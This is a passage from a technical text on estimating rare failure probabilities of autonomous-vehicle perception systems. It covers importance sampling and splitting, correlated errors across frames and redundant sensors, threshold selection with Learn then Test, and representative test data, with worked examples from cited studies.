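Arief and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier by adding normally distributed noise to every pixel of an image, so they knew the input distribution exactly. They trained a second network to predict which noisy images the classifier would get wrong, searched for the most likely of these, and centred the proposal on them. Importance sampling reached a relative error of 10% with 419,000 samples, where plain sampling needed 18.2 million. In a simulated driving task with a crash probability of about 2 in 100,000, it cut the number of samples by a factor of only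 2.4.

### A failure mode that the proposal misses

Suppose that the detector in the example also goes blind in low sun, for the whole of 1 encounter in 20,000. Its true failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. The engineer does not know this and changes only the probability of further misses, so low sun is as rare in the simulator as on the road. About four in five batches of 4,650 encounters contain no blinded encounter. The estimate from such a batch is about 0.5 in 10,000, half the true value, with a reported standard error of 10%. In the remaining batches, a single blinded encounter, with a weight of 1, raises the estimate to about 2.7 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over all batches, but a team usually runs only one. If the simulator has no low sun, even the average is too low.

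Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured this effect on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. They estimated the probability of a fall at about 2 in 100,000 from ten million plain runs. They then tried the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that repeatedly refits the proposal to the runs closest to failure. It learned to push the pendulum only in one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs, compared with 99 points for plain sampling with the same number of runs. Someone who judged the two methods by how well their repetitions agreed would have wrongly chosen the cross-entropy method.

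In their own method, the proposal depends on the system's current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. The average error fell to 4%. On three other simulated systems, including a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, it was between 2% and 6%. The reference values have errors of similar size, since ten million runs of the pendulum produced only about 200 falls.

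A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs, say 10%, from the operating distribution, so that no importance weight can exceed 10. Bounded weights also allow the use of concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses to obtain a guarantee that holds for any finite number of samples.

However, the safeguard gives little protection against an unknown failure mode, because only the plain runs can reach it. If none of the 465 plain runs in the example is blinded, the team can rule out, at 95% confidence, only modes that affect more than about 1 encounter in 155. Ruling out unknown modes down to 1 in 10,000 still takes 29,956 plain encounters, because importance sampling saves trials only on the kinds of failure that the proposal reaches.

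Finding all the likely errors is hard when there are many inputs. Arief and colleagues stopped their search after 72 hours and 100 of them, although they expected the classifier to have far more. They also offer a variant that aims to overestimate p. This is safer, but its result for the traffic signs was 14 times too high.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves all probabilities unchanged and restarts the runs that come closest to failure. The engineer defines intermediate levels that every failing run must pass. The failure probability is then the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of reaching each further level given the previous one.

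In the running example, the levels can be gaps of three, four and five missed frames:

1. The engineer simulates 20,000 encounters. In about 100 of them a gap reaches three frames, a share of 0.005. The simulator saves its complete state at that moment.
2. The engineer starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers. About 100 reach a gap of four frames, a share of 0.1. The simulator saves these states too.
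3. Another 1,000 runs start from the new states, and about 100 reach five frames, again a share of 0.1.

The estimate is 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 in 10,000. If all the runs within a stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. Plain sampling needs about 715,000 encounters for that precision, compared with 22,000 runs for splitting.

Splitting does not require a formula for the probability of a run, but the simulator must be able to save and restore its whole state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the product of the observed shares as an unbiased estimate under ideal independent sampling. In practice, 1,000 runs started from 100 saved states are not independent, because many of them share an early history. If most long gaps involve people in dark clothes, and only three of the saved states contain such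 a person, the later stages depend mainly on those three states, however many copies the engineer makes. The copies also need randomness after the restart, or each one will repeat the original.

The levels have to measure progress towards the failure. A level function that recorded only "detected" or "missed" would be useless here because it would not record how long the miss has lasted. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses this problem for models with timers by deriving the level function automatically from the timers' values. Earlier algorithms did not use those values and were ineffective when a failure depended on unlikely timing.

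Subset simulation, a close relative of splitting, is already used in industry. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, reports that practitioners use similar techniques in scenario-based testing. They named scenarios with many variables as the main limitation.

### Sampling the errors of a braking system

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies importance sampling to a perception error model. In the CARLA simulator, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind it. The car in front stops abruptly, and the follower makes an emergency stop only if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. An STL formula defines a crash as the distance falling below 2 m within 100 steps of 0.05 s.

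The detector was a YOLO network trained on KITTI's photographs, which look very different from CARLA's images. The researchers therefore trained a small network on 37,498 labelled objects to predict the probability that the detector would find an object, given its type, position, rotation and occlusion. At each step, the simulator used this probability to choose "detected" or "missed" at random.

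The proposal was a second network that set the detection probability according to the distance between the cars. The researchers first trained it on 100 ordinary simulations to imitate the error model. In each of ten stages, they then ran 100 simulations and retrained the network to make the most dangerous ones more likely. They computed the estimate from a final 100 simulations, for a total of 1,200.

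Of the final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash. The estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions. The learned proposal hardly changed the detector at safe distances and made it worse only where a miss was dangerous. A cruder proposal, which missed half the time at every distance, crashed in 77 of 100 runs but gave an estimate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The runs that crashed included so many unnecessary misses that each run's weight was almost zero.

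Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, which supports only an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the crash probability. Checking an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to within 10% would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ plain runs. The researchers therefore had no true value to compare the estimate with, and judged the method by how many crashes it produced and how likely those crashes were under the error model.

Two years later, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) made the missing comparison in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. They simulated a motorway lane change with an error model of a lidar detector and estimated how often the car breaks each of four traffic rules, using 100,000 plain runs as the reference. The table shows the probability of breaking each rule.

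| Rule | Reference | Importance sampling as in 2022 | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not obstruct traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not pass faster traffic lanes on the wrong side | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Importance sampling's estimate was more than 1,000 times too low for the first rule and far worse for the others. For the third rule, it found more violations from stage to stage while its estimate fell, which suggests the proposal was concentrating on a few unlikely violations. These errors also cast doubt on the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, although the braking task was simpler and its proposal had only one input.

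The splitting method uses STL robustness as its level function. It starts with 250 runs, and at each stage it replaces the 25 safest with copies of the remaining runs, restarted from where those runs crossed the new threshold. Its estimates for the first three rules are close to the reference. For the rarest rule, the estimate is seven times the reference and its spread is larger than the estimate, but the reference is based on only about five violations. The method is also sensitive to the number of runs replaced per stage. A poor choice can leave all the remaining runs with the same robustness, and the algorithm then cannot continue.

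No sampling method can correct the error model. In the braking study, each miss is drawn independently given the object's labelled properties, and a crash takes a long series of misses, so the estimated crash probability is very small. If one vehicle in a million were invisible to the detector for the whole approach, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the labels lack factors such as weather and time of day, and that their method depends on a well-calibrated error model.

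More recent work has moved to commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of an automated truck by adding noise to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead of it. In 2,000 plain simulations the truck never collided. With noise from a reinforcement-learning program, it collided in 94.6% of 300 simulations, but the program tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Noise from a diffusion model (a network that learns to generate samples from a distribution) caused nine collisions in 300 simulations, but these were more varied and much more likely under the assumed noise.

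Neither percentage is a failure probability in operation, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight the collisions. The 2,000 runs without a collision support only an upper limit of 1.5 in 1,000 on the collision probability. The collisions are useful for finding faults, since in five of the nine the truck could still have braked in time. The noise shifts the other vehicle's position but never removes the vehicle, so the tests do not cover missed detections. Warner and colleagues did not measure a real sensor's noise. They treat the simulated noise as the most an acceptable sensor may have, and argue that a sensor within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulations. But a sensor with small, persistent errors could be more dangerous than one with larger errors that average out.

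### Testing the parts separately

Decomposing the failure probability reduces the number of trials needed, even without a simulator. A car can hit an obstacle only if there is one on the road and the perception system misses it. Obstacles are rare, so a road test covers most of its distance without meeting one. The component-level analysis by Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoids this by bounding the obstacle rate and the miss probability separately and multiplying the bounds.

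Suppose a team wants to show, with 90% confidence, that a car has less than one collision per million kilometres. It can do this by showing that there is less than one obstacle per 1,000 km and that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles. The error probabilities allowed in the two studies, α₁ and α₂, must then add up to at most 10%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate the effort needed when both true values are half their limits. With an error probability of 8% for the detector study and 2% for the obstacle study, the team needs 15,922 detector trials and 26,498 km of observed road. Each study then has an 80% chance of establishing its bound, so both succeed with a probability of about 64%. A direct road test would take 2.3 million km without a collision, and the same car would pass it only 56% of the time.

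The team should give most of the error probability to the study whose data is harder to collect, and it has to fix the shares before seeing the data. In the running example, the claim of at most one failure in 500 hours combines a limit of 20 encounters an hour with the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. At 95% confidence, an equal split of 2.5% each requires 36,887 failure-free encounters. Counting pedestrians is easy, so the team could allow 0.5% for the count and 4.5% for the detector, which reduces the test to 31,010 encounters. If the two data sets are independent, the total error probability is α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, but this would let two equal shares rise only from 2.5% to 2.53%.

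The detector study can use single frames if the argument allows for dependence between them. A collision requires the system to miss the obstacle in every frame in which braking would still help. The probability of a collision is therefore at most the miss probability in any one of those frames, however the misses depend on one another. The team has to choose the frame in advance, because picking the one with the lowest measured miss rate would make the bound too low. To prove that a system is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead treat the misses as independent. With five frames and a miss probability of 1% in each, the probability of missing all five is 1 in 10 billion if the misses are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. Narrowing that range takes trials on whole encounters. Multiplying the miss probabilities of redundant sensors can also reduce the data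 needed, but only if their errors are independent.

Longer trips can be divided into scenarios. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) expresses the error probability of a sequence of scenarios as a function of the distribution of starting states. If an expert can only narrow down that distribution, a linear program can calculate the worst-case error probability.

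The multiplication is correct only if both studies cover the same mix of obstacles. Suppose nine in ten obstacles on the road are easy to see, and the detector misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The rest are hard to see, such as dark tyres, and it misses 1 in 100 of those. The overall miss probability is 1.09 in 1,000. If the detector is tested only with bright boxes on a closed track, the team will measure about 1 in 10,000, and the calculated collision rate will be too low by a factor of about 11.

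## When trials and errors are not independent

The calculations in the last two sections multiply probabilities, which is correct only for independent events. A claim about a detector depends on four kinds of independence. The trials must be independent of one another, or the team counts the same evidence several times. The frequency of five-frame gaps depends on whether the detector's errors in successive frames are independent. If a safety argument multiplies the miss probabilities of two detectors, their errors must be independent. The test data must be independent of the detector's development, or the detector may pass on cases already used to develop it. Each condition needs its own check. For example, encounters from a thousand separate drives can be independent trials even if the detector loses each pedestrian for many frames in a row.

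### How much a recording is worth

Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two yes-or-no events go together. It is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together. If the detector fails in each of two frames with probability p, and it has failed in one of them, the probability that it also fails in the other is

p + ρ(1 − p)

For rare failures this is almost equal to ρ. If the correlation between the frames of a recording is 0.5, a detector that fails in one frame therefore has a probability of about one half of failing in any other. That is plausible, because the frames share people, road and weather.

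Suppose a sequence has m frames and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures is

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the variance for independent frames, and the second adds the covariance of all the pairs. Dividing the whole by the first term gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of frames divided by the design effect is the number of independent frames that would give the same precision. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames in 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. With ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Labelling ten times as many frames from the same scenes would raise this only to about 300, because a scene is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent frames, however many of its frames are labelled.

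The same division is safe for a failure-free test, even though a bad detector's failures may all fall in a few sequences, which makes a clean record more likely. The probability that a sequence contains at least one failure is at least the squared mean number of failures divided by the mean of the squared number. For small p, a sequence is therefore at least as likely to reveal a failure as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. Showing that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100 takes 299 independent frames without a failure, so with ρ = 0.5 the whole nuScenes validation set is slightly too small.

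A record with no failures gives no information about ρ, because ρ describes how failures cluster. The team can take a value from a similar detector that has failed often enough to estimate it, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each sequence as a single frame.

Encounters can be dependent too. In the running example, a car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, so 29,956 encounters could come from 187 eight-hour drives. The 160 encounters in a drive share the same weather and the same dirt on the lens. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 16.9, and a record with no failures supports a limit of about 17 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Collecting the same number of encounters in one-hour drives on different days reduces the design effect to 2.9 and the limit to about 3 in 10,000.

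### The same data counted in frames and in sequences

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit matters. They trained two ensembles of PointPillars, a standard lidar detector, one on KITTI and one on nuScenes. Each ensemble has four networks that start from different random values, and it reports a car only if at least three networks place a box in nearly the same place. One measure of uncertainty grows as the boxes overlap less, and another as the networks' average confidence falls. The system rejects reports whose uncertainty is above a threshold, so that the average share of wrong reports among those it accepts stays below a limit.

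The researchers chose each threshold under one condition and used it unchanged under another. They moved thresholds between near and far distances on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets, which had separately trained detectors. For each move, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong reports in the new condition. They counted the target as met if the whole interval lay below the limit, missed if the whole interval lay above it, and undecided otherwise.

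The target limits were 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the exploratory limits were 0.1 and 0.05, all fixed in advance. There were too few data to select any threshold at 0.001 or 0.0001. Combining the other three limits with eight moves, two uncertainty measures and five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes. Of these, 168 were decided one way or the other when frames were treated as independent units, but only 5 when sequences were, all on nuScenes at the 0.1 limit.

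The zero-failure bound explains the difference. The table shows how many independent units with no wrong accepted reports the procedure needs to select a threshold at 5% error and to test it at 2.5% error.

| Limit on the share of wrong reports | Units to select a threshold | Units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,688 |

After setting aside some data for the candidate thresholds, the researchers had 68 nuScenes scenes for selection and 67 for testing. KITTI had only about 20 drives for each purpose, and there were 9 to 12 rain scenes for each. When each sequence counts as one trial, these are too few to show that any of the target limits was met on either dataset. Even whole scenes may not be independent, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous recording with the same car, day and weather.

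The frame counts are still somewhat informative. At a limit of 0.1, thresholds chosen at near distance or in clear weather often failed at far distance or in rain, while thresholds moved from the harder conditions to the easier ones held. The researchers repeated the analysis with whole sequences assigned to either selection or testing, though they still counted frames. Every move that had missed its target in at least four of the five divisions did so again. These failures are probably real, but frame counts do not justify the stated error probability. The number of independent units cannot exceed the number of frames, and it can be even lower than the number of sequences if scenes from one recording resemble each other. If the scenes were independent, the design effect implies that the nuScenes test scenes would supply 368 independent units as long as the correlation within a scene was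 below about 0.16. Patel and Jung leave estimating this dependence to future work.

The study also shows why a threshold can fail when conditions or datasets change. On KITTI, the share of wrong reports before any rejection rose from 34% at near distance to 76% at far distance, and the uncertainty measure separated correct from wrong reports less well. In rain, it separated them as well as before, but there were more wrong reports, and they were spread differently over the frames. The measure separated reports better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were lower on KITTI, so a threshold set on nuScenes accepted about 25% of KITTI's wrong reports, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Checking only how well the measure ranks reports would have revealed only the problem with distance.

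The moved thresholds that met the 0.01 limit kept at most 29% of the correct reports. The target does not limit misses, and rejection adds to them. Before rejection, the ensemble found only 40% of the annotated cars on nuScenes, where the researchers had trained it for half the usual time, and 86% on KITTI. If a threshold keeps 29% of the 40%, the planner receives about one annotated car in nine. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs a second target for missed objects, with its own count of independent units.

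### Misses that last

If a detector misses 1% of frames, the probability that it misses five given frames in a row depends on how its errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the probability of missing all five is 0.01 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.0041. If a miss always persists, it is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the probability that an encounter of 50 frames contains a gap of at least five frames.

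| Probability that a miss repeats | Five given frames all missed | Encounters with a five-frame gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent errors) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 220 million |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.41% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

If misses always persist, the missed frames belong to 1% of the pedestrians. If misses end after five frames on average, as they do with a repeat probability of 0.8, the same number of missed frames affects more pedestrians, so full persistence is not the worst case for encounters. With a miss rate of 1%, the repeat probability must be at most about 0.125 to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 encounters.

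Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how an assumption of independence enters a safety argument. They relate the per-frame errors of the PointPillars detector to crashes with a stopped car. The detector runs at 10 frames a second, and in their analysis a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55 during the approach. On 1,479 KITTI frames with a car ahead in an uncrowded scene, the detector missed the car in 5.2%, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is then about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 frames, so the adjusted rate was 11% and the probability about 1 in 500. Weighting the two probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gives almost exactly 1 in 10,000 per approach.

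Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. Suppose 1% of stopped cars are unusual in this way and account for about a fifth of the missed frames. At least 1% of approaches would then contain 14 misses, 100 times the calculated probability, even though the miss rate per frame would be the same. Salay and colleagues propose a different formula for each cause of error. Rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a car's reflective surface causes the same error in every frame.

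Measuring persistence requires labelled sequences. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes. They then fitted a Markov chain with the states "detected" and "missed" for each zone around the car and each of four levels of visibility. The zones are 30° wide and 10 m deep, and estimates for zones with little data draw on neighbouring zones. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had already used two-state chains to simulate a tracker that loses a vehicle for some frames.

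Two features of the data limit what we can learn about the running example from the fitted chains. nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, so for a detector that processes 10 frames a second, a five-frame gap contains one labelled frame and looks the same as a single miss. Piazzoni and colleagues also count a report as a match if it is up to 10 m from the object, so some of their detections would be misses under a stricter rule. Estimating the repeat probability requires labels at the detector's full frame rate.

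Some misses are brief. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes neural detectors that often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved. A detector can flicker briefly on most people and miss a few for long stretches, and the lengths of the gaps in detection show this. If every miss repeats with the same probability, the number of surviving gaps falls by the same factor with each further frame. Suppose that of 1,000 gaps, 100 reach two frames, 10 reach three, 6 reach four and 5 reach five. The first two steps suggest a repeat probability of 0.1, which predicts that one gap in 10,000 reaches five frames. The observed share is 50 times higher because nearly all the gaps that reach four frames belong to people the detector persistently misses.

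### Two detectors that miss the same person

Many vehicles carry several sensors, each with its own detector. A system that reacts when any detector reports a pedestrian misses one only if all the detectors do. If two detectors fail independently, the pair meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 when each fails in at most 1 encounter in 100. Showing that each detector meets its limit, with an error probability of 2.5% each, takes 368 failure-free encounters per detector, instead of 29,956 for the pair.

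This saving is why redundancy is popular in safety arguments. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing a complete system without further assumptions would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving. It proposes testing subsystems separately, assuming that the probability of a joint error is at most c times the product of the individual probabilities, for some modest c. It argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors.

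Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much test data independence would save and then tested the assumption on neural networks. They started from Germany's 2019 rate of one traffic death per 250 million km. In their most favourable case, an automated car has to be ten times safer than that, perception may use half of the permitted risk, and annotators label one frame every 10 m. Demonstrating this directly at 95% confidence would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three to 1.5 million.

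If two detectors each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.6, the detectors fail together in 0.6% of cases instead of 0.01%. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the number of frames Gottschalk and colleagues require for two subsystems from 52 million to 37 billion, because the correlation term dominates when p is very small.

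In their experiments, correlations were far higher than 0.01. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. When both networks were trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to 0.58 and 0.66, while using a different architecture or different starting values made almost no difference. Adding a training objective that penalised shared errors brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Five networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a stand-in for different sensors, had an average correlation of about 0.25.

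The networks' most confident errors were almost perfectly correlated. A fusion program that uses the output of the more confident network would not catch these errors. Wrong labels could explain some of them, since two good networks will both be marked wrong when the label is wrong.

These were toy tasks with error rates of 8% to 35%, and the researchers point out that the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. In a newer study using real sensor data, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 annotated objects. The first four columns of the table follow from their counts, and the last gives the correlation the counts imply.

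| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

In every row, the two detectors miss the same object more often than independence predicts. Part of the overall correlation comes from distance, which makes objects harder for both sensors to detect. The correlation is lower among objects within 10 m and among those between 10 and 30 m, but it does not disappear, since size and occlusion also affect both sensors. Misses by two sensors with different physics are still less correlated than misses by two similar networks given the same image.

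It is unclear how well these figures apply to rare failures. Within 10 m, joint misses are 1.8 times as frequent as independence predicts. If this ratio held for two detectors that each miss 1% of people, both would miss the same person in 1.8 of 10,000 cases. If the correlation of 0.16 held instead, both would miss in about 17 of 10,000. Neither is constant in the table, where the correlation falls from 0.51 for far objects to 0.16 for near ones while the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The counts also include distant and heavily hidden objects, and an object counts as missed if the reported box overlaps it too little, which happens more easily with cameras because they judge distance poorly.

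Proving that the correlation is low would save a team almost no data, as Butler and Finelli argued about independence between voting programs. Gottschalk and colleagues' approximation requires about 27,000 encounters to show with 95% confidence that the correlation is below 0.01, while testing the pair directly requires 29,956. In 27,000 encounters, two independent detectors, each with a miss probability of 1%, would miss the same person only about three times, so the estimate would depend on a handful of cases.

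Redundancy remains useful, because a second detector never increases the number of missed people if the system reacts to either one. But correlation removes most of the saving in tests. If ρ is known to be 0.6, each detector must fail in at most 1 in 6,000 encounters for the pair to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes about 22,100 encounters. It is better to test both on the same encounters and count joint failures, which requires no assumption about ρ. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) also measures joint failures directly, with a measure based on the share of errors in an image that all detectors have in common. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calls for an analysis of independence before a team divides a validation target among redundant sensors. It also describes a beta-binomial model that allows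 for dependent sensor errors.

### Test data that shaped the detector

A bound on the failure probability holds for a detector that the team fixed before seeing the test data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore calls it essential to validate on data that are separate from and independent of the development data. Teams often break this rule by comparing several versions on the test set and keeping the best one, even if they never train on that set.

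Suppose a team compares 100 settings of a detector on the same 29,956 encounters, and each setting fails on average in 2 of 10,000 encounters, twice the limit. Each setting has a 0.25% chance of finishing without a failure. The chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%, depending on how differently the settings behave, and the team would pick that one.

Patel and Jung avoid this problem with Learn then Test (LTT), a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It lets a team choose among many thresholds on one set of data and still state an error probability:

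1. The team lists the candidate thresholds in advance, starting with the one it expects to be safest.
2. For each candidate in turn, it calculates how probable such good results on the selection data would be if the true error rate were above the limit. The candidate passes if this probability is at most 5%.
3. The team stops at the first candidate that does not pass and uses the last one that did.

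This procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, because otherwise the team stops there or earlier. That threshold passes with probability at most 5%, so the chance of choosing a bad threshold is at most 5% however long the list is. A team that accepted any passing threshold, regardless of its position, would have to divide the 5% among all the candidates. With 100 candidates and a limit of 0.01, it would need 757 failure-free units instead of 299.

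In the running example, the list could contain the detector's score thresholds in increasing order, starting with one that lets through almost every report. With 29,956 encounters, LTT goes up the list and selects the last threshold before any encounter fails. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tuned their age-estimation software on its own test photos in essentially this way, which is why their bound remained valid after the tuning. LTT can also choose among different networks if the team has trained all of them on other data and fixed their order. It cannot cover a network that the team retrained after seeing which encounters failed.

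LTT still requires independent units, and splitting the data carelessly undermines this. If a team randomly assigns 45% of frames to the selection part and 45% to the test part, as Patel and Jung did in their frame-based analysis, about 70% of the test frames have a direct neighbour in the selection part. On nuScenes, that neighbour is half a second away and shows almost the same scene. Patel and Jung checked the effect by testing thresholds in the condition for which they had selected them, where missed targets should be rare. On nuScenes, none of 112 outcomes missed the target when frames were assigned at random, and 5 of 113 did when whole scenes were assigned to one part or the other. Both results are within the permitted 7.5%, but the zero is weak evidence because the thresholds were selected on nearly the same frames as those in the test part.

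Failed encounters are a team's most useful training examples. But if the team trains on them and removes only those from the test set, the remaining encounters are all ones the old detector passed, and a similar new detector will probably pass them too. The retrained detector therefore needs an entirely new set of encounters, drawn without regard to which ones were difficult for any earlier version.

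## When test data do not represent operation

The claim that a detector fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters requires test encounters that are independent and drawn from the same distribution as those in operation. If a team collects 29,956 independent encounters on streets that do not represent where the detector will operate, the results apply only to the streets tested.

### Representative and complete test sets

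A test set is representative if each kind of encounter appears in it in the same proportion as in operation. It is complete, or covers the ODD, if every kind appears at least once. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the difference with a program that tells dogs from cats, correctly identifying 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both test sets are complete, but neither is representative of Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

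In the running example, suppose that the detector fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters by day and in 1 of 1,000 at night. Night makes up 2% of the test but 20% of operation. The failure probabilities are then:

- in the test, 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00003
- in operation, 0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0002

The limit of 0.0001 lies between the detector's failure probability in the test and its failure probability in operation. The detector has a 41% chance of completing the 29,956 test encounters without a failure, but would have only a 0.2% chance in a representative test of the same size. The test includes about 600 night encounters, which is too few. The detector exceeds the limit wherever night accounts for more than 9% of encounters.

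Some test sets deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) selected frames from a driving dataset that were rich in small, hidden and crowded pedestrians. The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in these frames, and 98.5% of the frames contained a miss in a situation rated as risky, compared with 34% of randomly chosen frames. Such a set finds faults quickly, but the 87.3% and 98.5% figures do not estimate how often the detector fails on the road.

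### Conditions that nobody has recorded

A representative test also bounds the rate of failures in conditions that nobody has thought of. If the detector always fails in such conditions, 29,956 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence that these conditions together make up no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The team does not need to know that the conditions exist.

This no longer works if the test cannot reach a condition that occurs in operation. If the test cars drive only from April to October in a place with snowy winters, the probability of drawing an encounter in snow is zero, and a million encounters without an error provide no information about performance in snow.

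Between these extremes, if every kind of encounter appears in the test at least 1/k times as often as in operation, the failure probability in operation is at most k times that in the test. In the example, night encounters are ten times rarer in the test than in operation, so 29,956 encounters without a failure support a limit of only 10 in 10,000. To use this rule, a team needs a value of k that also holds for the conditions it has overlooked.

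### Weighting the failure rate in each condition

If a team knows how often each condition occurs, it can measure the failure probability in each one and add them up. With frequencies w₁, w₂ and so on, and failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

In the running example, a failure-free test needs at least 5,992 encounters at night, which is 20% of 29,956, and 23,965 by day. The team already has enough daytime encounters but must add about 5,400 at night. The detector would fail about six times in 5,992 night encounters, so it would almost certainly fail the larger test.

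The weights should be the frequencies of the conditions in operation, so they usually have to come from outside the test data. Salay and colleagues use this formula for their stopped-car scenario, with crowded and uncrowded scenes as the two conditions. They take the frequency of crowded scenes from KITTI, where it is 3.5%, and raise it to 4.3% to allow for sampling error. This frequency suits their ODD, which they define as the conditions in KITTI, clear summer days in a small German city, but it could be wrong elsewhere. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the calculated probability of 1 in 10,000, so in a city with twice as many crowded scenes the probability would be about 1.9 in 10,000. For the frequencies of other conditions, Salay and colleagues suggest sources such as weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics.

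*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, defined as a combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. Each estimate has an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. When the car is unsure which situation it is in, the program splits the evidence between the possible situations. If rain has a probability of 80% and dry weather 20%, one miss adds 0.8 to the count of misses in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry weather.

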